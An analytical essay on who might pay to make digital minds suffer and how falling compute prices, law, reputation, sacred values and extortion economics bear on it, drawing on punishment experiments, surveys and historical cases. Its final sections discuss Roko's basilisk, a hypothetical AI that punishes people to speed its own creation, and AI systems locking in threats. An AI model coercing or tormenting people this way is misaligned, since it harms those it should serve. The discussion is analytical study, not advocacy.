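Video games let people be cruel at no cost and with no victim, yet most players who have the choice seem to prefer being good. John Ebenger, who worked on the *Mass Effect* series, said in 2020 that about 92% of its players chose the virtuous "Paragon" path over the ruthless "Renegade" one. But the Renegade path is not the same as torture, and many players of other games kill thousands of characters without hesitation.

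How players treat characters they know to be unreal is weak evidence of how they would treat real victims. Buckels and colleagues also asked the students in their noise experiment about cruelty they enjoyed watching, with items such as "In video games, I like the realistic blood spurts". Among the students who could blast without having to work for it, this score had a marginally significant correlation of 0.33 with the strength of the blasts. The correlation was 0.57 for a score of how much students enjoyed hurting people themselves. People who would hurt someone may be slightly more likely to enjoy gore, but most people who enjoy violent games probably would not hurt anyone.

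Chatbots are a better test in one respect, because some users suspect that chatbots have feelings. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots. They searched for hostile phrases and used the results of OpenAI's moderation software, which detects harmful content. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of their messages.

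Little of this looks like sadism. The most common kinds were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules (0.35% of messages), and sexual coercion (0.32%). Jailbreakers want the chatbot to do something for them. Messages flagged for swearing, insults or threats became more common as conversations went on, which suggests that users were getting frustrated. Users were also more hostile after the chatbot apologised. Zeng and colleagues suspect that they were annoyed at getting an apology instead of a correct answer, whereas a sadist might enjoy the apology. The researchers warn that visitors to a testing site may behave differently from ordinary users.

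People who use chatbots for company have more reason to treat them as someone. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, found that when a conversation turned harmful, the user had started it in the great majority of cases. The chatbots tended to play along. Some people also write online about enjoying putting chatbot characters through gory or distressing scenes. Many of them would presumably stop if they believed the characters could feel it, as most readers of horror novels would. But some might not, and a few might enjoy it more. No experiment has yet separated these groups, although researchers could easily ask users whether they would pay extra for a character that really suffered.

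### When a fake will do

A person who wants entertainment can use a program that plays a victim instead of a mind that suffers. This substitute is less exotic than the direct brain stimulation that Bostrom suggested. The program has to produce only the words, sounds and pictures that the person notices, while a real victim also needs whatever processes make it suffer.

Neither experiment by Buckels and colleagues had a real victim, since the bugs survived and the opponent in the noise game didn't exist. The students who chose to kill bugs still enjoyed it, because they believed the bugs were dying. Believing that a victim is suffering is evidently enough for this kind of pleasure, and many people can enjoy a film or a game without that belief.

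The time it takes to watch also limits how much simulation a thrill-seeker would want to run. Someone who torments a digital mind for an hour a day can pause it for the other 23. At $2.95 an hour, this costs about $1,077 a year, compared with $25,842 for a mind that runs continuously. Since nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day, a person who wants only the experience of tormenting someone would have little use for thousands of victims. This limit doesn't apply to a person who wants the suffering itself and would keep the victims running even when nobody was watching.

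A fake would not satisfy that second person. But a sadist who buys a victim from someone else cannot check whether it is real, because nobody has a reliable test for suffering in a program. A dishonest seller could supply the cheapest program that looks convincing. If fakes are cheaper than minds, much of the market for real victims might consist of fakes. A sadist with the skill to copy an emulated brain and run it on their own hardware would be harder to fool.

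This reasoning depends on fakes being cheaper than real minds, which may not be true. Building a program that can pass for a terrified person over many months could be expensive, while copying a stolen file of a real person costs almost nothing. A seller might then use real minds to entertain customers who would be just as happy with fakes. A very good fake might also be conscious, a possibility that Bostrom left open.

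Price therefore most effectively deters people who want a thrill and don't mind how they get it. As long as a fake or some other pleasure is cheaper, they have a reason to choose it, even if both cost only a few cents. For now, price also deters people who are curious or bored and might try torture for ten cents but not for $71 a day. It does little to deter someone who insists on a real victim and can afford one.

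Such people might be very rare and still have many victims. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants real suffering and will spend $1,000 a year on it, roughly what other people spend on a hobby. At today's central cost estimate, each could simulate one victim for about two weeks a year, which averages out to about 300 victims at any given moment. After a thousandfold fall in price, each could simulate 38 victims all year, or about 300,000 in total.

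### Law, companies and reputation

Where computing is cheap, its price cannot stop these buyers, so something else would have to. The law currently offers little protection, since no country appears to punish cruelty to a computer program as such.

In the United States, the legal debate in 2026 has been about whether AI systems can be persons. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that state legislator Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that they can't, and that nobody can use an AI system as a shield from criminal liability. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes a Delaware proposal that would instead give an AI agent a legal entity through which it could sign contracts, own property and be sued, under official supervision. These powers are for doing business, and an AI agent could have all of them without being protected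 from torture.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness in general. Someone could agree with them about personhood and still support a ban on torturing digital minds. Many countries punish cruelty to animals without treating animals as legal persons.

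Such a ban would be hard to apply, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a program suffered, and the defendant could answer that the program was only imitating suffering. A law could avoid this problem by restricting what people run, whether or not it suffers, for example by requiring a licence for any emulation of a human brain. But a rule like that would not cover minds with unfamiliar designs, which might suffer just as much.

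A few companies have taken small steps against abuse of their models. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have interests that matter morally, though the user could immediately start a new conversation. Such measures affect only people who use a company's own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to accept any treatment, or to beg for mercy on request.

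Companies that rent out computers are better able to stop such a simulation, because they can close the customer's account. But they would first have to notice what the customer was doing. A simulation of a suffering mind uses the same chips and electricity as any other large program, and inspecting every customer's work would drive away businesses with secrets to protect. A host might act on a tip or a news report, but it would probably miss a careful customer.

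Concern for reputation strongly restrains people when others can see what they do. In the one-round version of the money game, players were about two and a half times as likely to destroy money when the victim couldn't tell who had done it, even though the victim had no chance to retaliate. Jeon and Mago also review an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia that compared different degrees of secrecy. In it, 15.8% of players destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person what they had done, 29.8% when they were anonymous only to each other, and 19.4% when they were completely anonymous, so more secrecy doesn't always make people crueller.

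Someone running a simulation alone at home has little to fear for their reputation. An online group could be even more willing to cause suffering. In experiments, people who shared responsibility for a decision were about three times as likely to destroy money as people who decided alone. Members of a forum who voted on what to do next to a captive mind might each feel that the others were to blame. Destruction fell in the experiments when people had to justify their choices to the group or act in the open, so a forum might be less cruel if its members weren't anonymous.

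### Private machines

Any effective ban would eventually have to cover computers that people own, and the authorities can't find out what runs on those without looking. Cruelty to a simulation would be harder to detect than cruelty to an animal, because a program makes no noise for neighbours to hear and leaves no injuries for a vet to see and no body. Some people doubt that this is a new problem, since anyone can already torture an animal in secret. They point out that most people don't, and that society doesn't put cameras in every home to catch those who do.

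In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish private possession of child pornography, largely because making it harms real children. By that reasoning, privacy would protect someone who torments a fake victim but not necessarily someone who torments a real one. The police would still need grounds for a search, and they could not tell the two apart from the outside.

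Automatic checks would avoid searches of people's homes, but they have met strong resistance even when the purpose was popular. In August 2021, Apple announced software that would compare photos on customers' devices with a list of known child abuse images before the photos went to its cloud storage. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand that Apple add other material to the list. Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A check for digital torture would be more intrusive, because it would have to examine running programs, and less accurate, because there is no list of what suffering looks like in code.

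Governments could avoid much of this conflict by watching large machines instead of small ones. An emulated human brain would probably need far more memory than a gaming computer has, so for now running one at a useful speed would take something like a data centre. There are far fewer data centres than home computers, and inspecting them wouldn't expose anyone's private photos or letters. Inspections could protect emulated people as long as private buyers can't get that much fast memory, but they wouldn't protect a more compact mind that fits on a home computer.

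## Revenge, punishment and ideology

Many people who would never torment an innocent stranger want wrongdoers to suffer. They have little reason to hide this wish, because they see it as a wish for justice. A convincing fake would not satisfy them, since they want the guilty person to suffer. Economists have measured how much of their own money people will give up to punish a cheater, and how that amount changes with the price of punishing.

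### Paying to punish cheats

The best-known experiments are by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In the version they published in 2002, 240 students played in groups of four. Each round, every student received 20 units of money and could put some of it into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. The group as a whole gained, but the contributor lost 0.6 units for each unit contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing and benefit from what the others put in.

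The students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each unit they spent took three from the target. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher couldn't profit if the target behaved better later. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once in six rounds, and about a third more than five times. They mostly punished people who had contributed less than average.

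This behaviour might come from anger that takes no account of cost. To find out, Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, varied the price. Their 216 students played five rounds in groups of three, with new partners each time. Before deciding whether to punish, each student learned what it would cost to destroy one dollar of another player's earnings. The price was random and ranged from nothing to $1.20. (These were experimental dollars, worth 25 US cents each.)

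Students bought less punishment when it cost more. On average, they destroyed over $3 of each partner's earnings when punishment was free, $1.95 when destroying a dollar cost 5 cents, 49 cents when it cost 60 cents and 38 cents when it cost $1.20. At the top price, a punisher lost more than the target did, but 14 of the 72 students who faced that price still punished someone.

When punishment was free, students still left the other player's money alone in 44% of decisions, and they took the most from those who had contributed least. Anderson and Putterman estimated that 31% of the students hardly ever punished, 47% punished mainly low contributors, and 22% punished often, with little regard to what the target had contributed. The last two groups bought less punishment when the price was higher.

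*The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006) reports a similar experiment with 72 students over 15 rounds. Destroying one unit of another player's money cost between a quarter of a unit and four units. In the sessions where the price rose over time, no student punished anyone in the last three rounds, when the price was four units. Across the experiment, students who punished others spent an average of 14% of their income on it, even though the people they punished didn't contribute more afterwards.

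### What cheaper punishment would buy

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays the same over a large change in price, the quantity grows by a factor of

(old price ÷ new price)^elasticity.

If the price falls tenfold, an elasticity of 0.5 raises the quantity about threefold and one of 1.5 raises it about thirtyfold.

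| Elasticity | Quantity after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall | Quantity after a thousandfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2.2 times | 22% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 32 times |
| 0.79 | 6.2 times | 62% | 234 times |
| 1.22 | 17 times | 166% | 4,600 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316% | 32,000 times |

*Quantity and spending compared with their levels before the price fell.*

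Carpenter estimated an elasticity of 1.22 from the raw data, and 0.79 after adjusting for factors such as how much the punisher and the target had contributed. Anderson and Putterman's averages for prices of 5 and 60 cents imply about 0.55. If demand for suffering simulations had an elasticity below one, people would spend less on them as computing became cheaper, but there would be more victims. Total suffering could therefore rise even as punishment's share of the world's computing budget shrank.

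The most committed punishers may respond least to price. Carpenter found a price elasticity of about 1.03 among students who contributed little but punished other low contributors. The elasticity was 0.34 among students who contributed generously and punished low contributors, and he couldn't rule out that price had no effect on them. He thinks they were following a moral rule. Raising the price of punishment would do little to deter people like this, and lowering it wouldn't lead them to punish much more.

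Carpenter also tested whether students punished more when they had earned more. They did not, and the raw data showed slightly less punishment at higher incomes. This is some evidence against the idea that people start paying for revenge as they grow rich. But the students earned only about $26 each, so their incomes differed far less than those of an ordinary person and a billionaire.

These experiments, too, involved only small sums. The highest price was 16 times the lowest price above zero in one and 24 times in the other, so nobody has observed how people respond to a thousandfold fall. A sense of proportion might lead punishers to stop buying more punishment long before the price fell that far. Someone who believes an enemy deserves ten years of pain will buy ten years if the price is low enough, and then stop. In both experiments, students punished worse cheats more heavily, which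 suggests that they had some idea of a fitting amount.

### Punishing in secret

Some of the students in these games may also have punished cheats to teach them a lesson. That motive wouldn't be a reason to run a hidden hell, because nobody would learn anything from it. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) separated this motive from revenge by letting people punish someone who would never find out.

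In their game, the punisher and a bystander each entrusted five Swiss francs to a third player. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the third player decided how much to return. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend any of it to reduce the third player's payment, by two francs for each franc spent. In some rounds the third player would learn about the punishment, but in others they would see only their final payment, which could have come about in many ways, and would never know that anyone had reduced it.

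The 111 punishers, all men, spent more on punishment when the target would find out. But they also punished secretly, and they spent more to punish people who had returned nothing than people who had been fair. They did this even when the cheat had wronged only the bystander, though less strongly. They punished less when a computer had chosen how much to return, so envy of the other player's money can't fully explain the punishment.

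Secret punishment deters nobody, so a person who pays for it might also pay for a hell that nobody knows about. *Does suffering suffice?*, a study of the view that suffering alone is what wrongdoers deserve, suggests another explanation for secret punishment, which is that people may be keeping to a habit formed in ordinary life, where punishing cheats earns trust. The targets in the game also lost money without noticing, so the punishers wanted them to be worse off but not necessarily to suffer.

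Students and young men may also be unusually keen on punishment. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) reports a study of 2,010 people in representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person played six games and could pay 10 pence in each to reduce another player's money, usually by 30 pence, whether or not that player had stolen. The researchers compared each person's choices with the patterns expected from different motives, such as revenge, deterrence or a wish for equal payments. The most common strategy was never to punish anyone. The choices of those who did punish fitted a wish for equal payments better than a wish to change how others behave.

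### Values that are not for sale

Experiments with small sums may miss people who refuse on principle to weigh a cause against money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies sacred values, which people consider so important that it is wrong even to compare them with ordinary goods. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. They condemned an administrator who chose the money, and they thought less of one who chose the boy after long thought than of one who chose him at once.

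Opportunity cost influences people only if they are willing to weigh what they want against the money they would give up. A data centre owner who could earn a million dollars in rent has to ask whether tormenting someone is worth more than that, but an owner who believes that God or history demands the torment would consider the question a betrayal. Offering such people money can make them more hostile. In a 2007 study by the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues, adding money to a proposed peace deal angered Israelis and Palestinians who regarded the disputed issues as sacred. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites this research and argues that fanatics hold sacred values more often and more intensely than other people.

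But the trade-off remains even if nobody is willing to think about it. A processor that simulates a heretic's torment can't design weapons at the same time, so a regime that feels bound both to punish heretics and to defend the faithful has to divide its machines between the two. Althaus and his co-authors give imperial Japan as an example of a state for which surrender was close to unthinkable. It fought on after losing its navy and air force, while American bombers burned its cities. It surrendered only after the second atomic bomb, so even this value gave way when the losses were great enough.

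Sacred values can also protect victims. Many people would refuse to torture anyone, no matter how much money they were offered. Refusing takes no computing power, while acting on a duty to punish takes more with each victim. If both values were equally common and equally strong, people would find it easier to keep to the refusal, although this wouldn't stop others from torturing.

### Who would create a hell

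To find out how many people support extreme, endless punishment, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept the answers of only 1,084 people, who had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and given a valid age. They also asked what share of humanity deserved an extremely happy life and what share deserved unbearable pain forever, and dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

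Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell didn't exist, people should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever"; that the respondent would, if able, create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that the world should have such a system.

For the combined measure, the researchers counted people only if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved pain without end.

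| Statement | Combined measure: US, UK, Pakistan | Combined measure: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreement alone: US, UK | Agreement alone: other four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |

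*Results from Althaus and his co-authors. The US and UK figures for agreement alone come from one of the two websites they used to recruit people.*

More than half of the respondents kept in the analysis said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Seven per cent of humanity is over 500 million people, far more than the few mass murderers most people probably think of when they hear the word "evil".

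Wanting to create hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with scores on a sadism questionnaire, which the researchers had chosen because it had no questions about people who deserve to suffer. Most of the differences in how people felt about hell therefore had little to do with a general taste for cruelty. Wanting to create hell was slightly more correlated, from 0.26 to 0.37, with several statements meant to detect fanaticism, such as that some people, texts or traditions are always right and nobody should doubt them. In Buhler's wider sense of the word, anyone who truly wants evil people to suffer forever is a sadist towards them, whatever their score on the questionnaire. An estimate of demand based only on people who enjoy cruelty would miss many people who want this kind of punishment.

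Althaus and his co-authors warn against taking the percentages literally. People who answer online surveys for money often hurry, and some may have used the questions to express strong disapproval of evil. The statements may have meant slightly different things in different languages. The samples were also not representative. In one of the two US samples, 39% of people said they were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in the other, much closer to the national figure.

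The Pakistani results were the least reliable. Only 13% of respondents there met the conditions for inclusion. Of those, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only about half of that group also chose "Forever" as the length of punishment. Adding the question about the share of humanity reduced the figure to 10.5%. Some respondents may have wanted hell to exist only as a warning, and a fake hell would be enough for that.

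Support was somewhat lower but similar when the researchers applied stricter screening, which left 748 people. These respondents also had to be fluent in the survey's language, give two shares that didn't contradict each other at all, and show in their written answers that they had taken the survey seriously. Careless answers therefore probably don't account for all of the support. The survey is decent evidence that a substantial minority will endorse an eternal hell in several ways when asked, but much weaker evidence about the exact size of that minority in any country.

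### From agreeing to paying

None of the three statements mentioned a price. In a 2001 review of experiments, the economists John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay for something about threefold on average when they didn't have to pay it. The gap could be much larger for building a hell, because most respondents had probably never considered it and some would surely recoil from actually doing it.

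At today's prices, the cost would stop almost everyone. If 1% of humanity deserved torment, simulating all 80 million of them would cost about $2.1 trillion a year, at the central estimate of $25,842 a year for each human-like mind. If 11% of American adults, or about 29 million people, shared the bill, each would owe about $71,000 a year, or about $71 a year if prices fell a thousandfold.

Punishing a single enemy forever is much cheaper than it sounds. If computing never became cheaper, someone could invest $517,000 at a 5% return and use the income to rent the computing power indefinitely. If rents fell by a third every year, roughly the recent trend, the total would be only three times the first year's rent, or about $78,000. Prices can't fall like that forever, but the first decade would account for most of the bill.

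Religious belief may reduce the demand as well as increase it. Someone who is sure that God already punishes the wicked has no reason to pay for a second hell. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building one, and they expect most believers would call the idea blasphemous, but they worry about people who misread scripture and try to make it come true. People who aren't religious may still want a hell, since China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was among the three countries with the highest support.

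The difference between agreeing and acting might also shrink. Althaus and his co-authors point out that with a sufficiently powerful AI system, carrying out a wish could take no more effort than answering a survey. The owner would tell the system what to do and never have to see the result. This would remove the effort and the revulsion but not the opportunity cost, which would still depend on what else the owner wanted to use the machines for.

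### What the death penalty costs

Governments can use taxpayers' money to punish people on a scale that no individual could afford. Many US states keep the death penalty even though it costs much more than life imprisonment. Ohio's attorney general, drawing on a state fiscal analysis, has put the extra cost at between $1 million and $3 million per case. A 2015 study at Seattle University found that seeking the death penalty in Washington State added about $1 million to the average cost of a case.

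In 2011, the federal judge Arthur Alarcón and the law professor Paula Mitchell estimated that California had spent about $4 billion on capital punishment since 1978. The state had executed 13 people in that time, at about $308 million each. In 2016, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office told voters that replacing the death penalty with life imprisonment would save around $150 million a year. Voters chose to keep the death penalty by 53% to 47%.

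These voters may still have cared about cost. The $150 million a year came to only about $4 for each Californian, and no single voter could expect to decide the result, so voting to keep the death penalty cost an individual almost nothing. Some supporters also wrongly believe that the death penalty saves money. When the polling company Gallup asked Americans in 2014 why they favoured it, 14% gave this reason and 35% gave some version of "an eye for an eye".

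In *When Punishment Doesn't Pay*, Ouss and Peysakhovich (2015) offer an explanation for choices like this. They argue that people treat punishment as a private good, which they buy for the satisfaction, or "cold glow", it gives them. If so, people may not consider what a punishment costs everyone else or what good it does. Their experiments showed that individual choices can add up to too much or too little punishment for society as a whole. A state that let its citizens vote on a digital hell could have the same problem, since each voter would get the full satisfaction of seeing the wicked suffer but pay only a tiny part of the cost.

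Officials who face the cost more directly seem to respond to it. In many states, counties pay for much of a capital trial. The economist Katherine Baicker found that they covered the expense mainly by raising taxes, and perhaps by spending a little less on police and roads. Some prosecutors have given cost as a reason not to seek a death sentence. New death sentences in the United States have fallen from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to about two dozen. Cost may be one reason, but murder also became less common, more states let juries choose life without parole, and DNA tests exposed wrongful convictions.

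Most of the money spent on death penalty cases pays for lawyers, expert witnesses, longer trials and years of appeals, which exist to protect the accused. A government that doesn't care about such protections can kill people cheaply, and a fanatical government is unlikely to give its digital prisoners a fair trial. The death penalty is also not designed to cause suffering. Many supporters want murderers to die but not to suffer, and some opponents consider life in prison the harsher punishment. The death penalty is therefore better evidence of how much people will let the state spend on retribution than of how much they would pay to make someone suffer.

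### Deportations during a losing war

Nazi Germany may have sacrificed its own survival to an ideology. It continued to deport and murder Jews while it was losing the Second World War. In *Holocaust versus Wehrmacht* (2014), the historian Yaron Pasher argued that this seriously harmed the German army. He pointed out that deportation trains were running when the army badly needed transport: before Moscow in 1941, around Stalingrad in 1942 and after the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944.

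Alfred Mierzejewski, a historian of the German railway, and Peter Hayes, a historian of the Holocaust, both conclude that deporting Jews took up very little of the railway's capacity. Roughly 2,000 trains carried about three million Jews over the course of the war, and the railway ran more than 20,000 trains on an ordinary day. Between mid-May and early July 1944, while the Allies landed in France and the Soviet army broke through in the east, 147 trains, fewer than three a day, took about 437,000 Jews out of Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz.

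On those figures, about one train in ten thousand was a deportation train. That count may understate the burden, because these trains often travelled long distances on crowded eastern lines where locomotives were scarce. But even if each one used as much capacity as ten ordinary trains, together they would have used only about 0.1% of the railways' capacity. A few hundred more trains in the right places might have helped the army, but they probably wouldn't have changed the course of the war.

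The army also usually took priority over deportations. The authorities suspended deportations in occupied Poland for about two weeks in the summer of 1942, to free the railway for an offensive, and again for about a month that winter. In January 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had to write to the transport ministry to ask for more trains. He would not have had to ask if the regime had been indifferent to other uses for them. The regime also recovered much of the expense by stealing its victims' property, and Hayes describes the murders as largely self-financing.

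The loss of workers is better evidence of indifference to cost. Germany was so short of labour that it brought in millions of foreigners, many of them by force, while it was killing Jews who could have worked. In November 1941, officials in the occupied Baltic region asked Berlin whether they should spare Jews whom the economy needed. The ministry for the occupied eastern territories replied the following month that economic considerations should play no part. This is close to a sacred value in Tetlock's sense, since the ministry refused to weigh the murders against economic loss at all.

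In September 1942, Curt von Gienanth, the German army's commander in occupied Poland, warned that removing Jewish workers would damage war production, and asked for a delay until he could replace them. He estimated that there were 300,000, including about 100,000 skilled workers. Himmler rejected the request, and Gienanth soon lost his post. But the SS kept some prisoners alive for forced labour, and in 1944 Germany sent tens of thousands of Hungarian Jews to work for its war industry.

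The Nazi leaders would not have called these costs a waste, because they believed that Jews were behind the war and that killing them was part of winning it. They also aimed to destroy a people. The killers inflicted terrible suffering, often deliberately, but many of their methods served to kill quickly and cheaply. The case therefore can't show how much they would have spent just to cause suffering.

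The Nazi deportations show how small a share of its resources a murderous state may need. Nazi Germany used 0.01% of its trains for them. If a future regime gave the same share of its computers to a digital hell, the rest would remain for the army and the economy, and its generals would have little reason to complain. They might still object to losing workers, as Gienanth did, if the regime also killed or imprisoned the people who kept the computers running.

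## Threats and payments to abstain

Sadists, avengers and fanatics all want someone to suffer. An actor who doesn't want this may still find suffering useful, because other people would pay to prevent it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he pays, she spends them on things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Alice could make the same threat with digital minds, and she could copy as many of them as she liked.

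The motive premise doesn't cover people like Alice. She doesn't value suffering and would rather get the money without causing it, like the torturer who only wanted a password. Threatening to cause suffering is useful to her only because Bob cares about it, and the more he cares, the more she can demand. She could also threaten to withhold some good that Bob values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think a threat of harm usually gives more leverage for the same cost.

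### When a threat pays

Suppose a threat gains *G* if the target yields and costs *C* to carry out if the target refuses. If targets refuse with probability *q*, the threat pays on average when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qC*,

which is the same as *q* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*). If *G* is 100 and *C* is 1, a threat pays as long as targets refuse less than about 99% of the time.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Refusal rate below which it pays | Refusals for each payment at that rate |
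|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 99.999% | 100,000 |

*The threatener gains 100 if the target yields.*

Cheaper compute lowers *C*. Tormenting one human-like mind for a year would cost about $26,000 at the central estimate, so threatening to do so unless paid $1 million would be profitable if slightly more than 2.5% of targets paid. If prices fell a thousandfold, about three in 100,000 would be enough. A threatener could also threaten to torment a thousand times as many minds for the same cost.

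Threats that almost never succeed could therefore still be worth making, and they would cause the most suffering, because a threatener who always followed through could carry out a hundred or even a hundred thousand threats for every target who paid.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* lists several conditions for extortion to work well, including that the threatener can gain much more than it can lose and that the threat hurts the target much more than it costs to carry out. Cheap compute makes both conditions easier to meet.

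### Retaliation, reputation and refusal

The formula counts only the cost of running the simulation. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, also considers how the target and others might respond. In its example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formula, her threat pays if Bob is less than 67% likely to refuse. Now suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and will certainly press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat would then cost her $2,500, so the threat pays only if he is less than 29% likely to refuse.

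Cheaper computing would not reduce that extra $2,000. Once a simulation costs next to nothing, fear of retaliation may be almost the only thing that deters a threatener. Bob could also punish Alice for making the threat, even if he gave in to it. If that punishment cost her more than $1,000, the threat would never be profitable, however little it cost to carry out.

A reputation for making threats can drive away future trading partners, but it can also win respect, as it does in the mafia, and make later threats more believable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively concludes that the effect on reputation is usually bad for the threatener. The target's reputation matters too, because giving in to a demand for $1,000 may encourage others to make demands and so cost the target far more than $1,000.

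Retaliation is most likely when a threat offends many powerful people. A threat to torture children would turn almost everyone against whoever made it, but a threat to torture digital minds might offend only the few people who believe such minds can suffer. A threatener could then extort those few with little fear of retaliation from anyone else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that general disapproval of extortion would protect them better than disapproval of particular harms, because it would cover people with unusual values.

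If Bob refuses every threat on principle, Alice gains nothing by threatening him, even if the threat costs her only a cent. But to be deterred, she has to believe that he will never give in. When *G* is 100 and *C* is 1, a 1% chance that he will yield is enough to make the threat worth trying. When *C* is 0.001, one chance in 100,000 is enough. As harm gets cheaper, Alice has to be more certain that Bob will refuse for his policy to deter her.

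### Why anyone would carry out a refused threat

Once Bob has refused, running the simulation costs Alice money and gains her nothing. If she cares only about money, she won't do it, and if Bob knows this, he can safely refuse. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. By this reasoning, perfectly rational players who meet only once never carry out threats.

People sometimes make choices that cost both themselves and someone else money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Rejecting an offer means giving up money, yet people commonly reject offers they consider unfair.

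Even an actor not prone to anger may carry out a threat to protect its reputation. When *G* is 100 and *C* is 1, carrying out one threat after the target refuses is worthwhile if it makes the target of one later threat one percentage point more likely to yield.

An actor may also have committed itself in advance to carrying out a threat. If Alice gives up the power to change her mind, and Bob knows it, he can no longer count on her to back down. She commits because she expects him to yield, so she expects never to pay for the simulation. If he refuses anyway, the simulation runs and the money is wasted, though the commitment may have looked profitable when she made it.

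Advanced AI systems might be able to make such commitments more convincingly than people can, for example by handing a decision to a program whose code anyone can inspect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that this could make conflicts worse as well as better. Two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource before either could see the other's commitment. Similarly, a threat could be carried out because the threatener was bound to follow through and the target was bound to refuse.

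Better information might not prevent this. If each side could read the other's program, the threatener might leave the target alone after seeing that it will refuse, or the target might give in after seeing that the threatener will follow through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer as to which side would prevail.

A threatener would always rather bluff than pay for a real simulation. Alice could fool Bob with a convincing fake, as a dishonest seller could fool a sadist. That would spare the victims, but Bob might come to doubt all such threats and refuse to give in more often, even when the threat is real.

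Executed threats could do great damage even if they used only a small share of all resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that they use 1%. If the worst harms weigh as much as the best goods, the future loses two percentage points of its potential value, one because those resources do no good and one because they do harm. If the harms weigh 100 times as much, they outweigh all the good that the other 99% can produce.

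### Roko's basilisk

Roko's 2010 thought experiment is an extreme test of whether anyone would carry out a threat, because the threat comes from an AI that doesn't exist yet. He imagined a benevolent AI that would pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and want people to create it as early as possible because of the good it could do. According to the forum's article *Roko's basilisk*, he feared that such an AI might punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing it. If people foresaw the punishment, they would give more. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way.

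The standard objection is that punishing people afterwards would waste resources. This follows from causal decision theory, the most popular theory of rational choice among specialists, on which agents should judge an act by what it will cause. By the time the AI exists, people have already given their money or kept it, and torture cannot change that.

Roko relied on other theories, including one that Yudkowsky had proposed, which also consider whether decisions match even when neither causes the other. Suppose two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because it pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy who will make the same choice, both will get $10 or both will get $1, so Yudkowsky's theory recommends cooperating.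 Similarly, if people in 2010 could predict exactly what the AI would do, their donations would depend on whether it was the kind of AI that punishes, which might give it a reason to be that kind.

Yudkowsky accepted that such theories challenge the standard objection, but he saw other obstacles. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out. People would have to know the AI's reasoning in great detail to rule out a bluff, and he thought nobody on Earth knew enough. They could also resolve to ignore all such blackmail, and the AI would then gain nothing from it.

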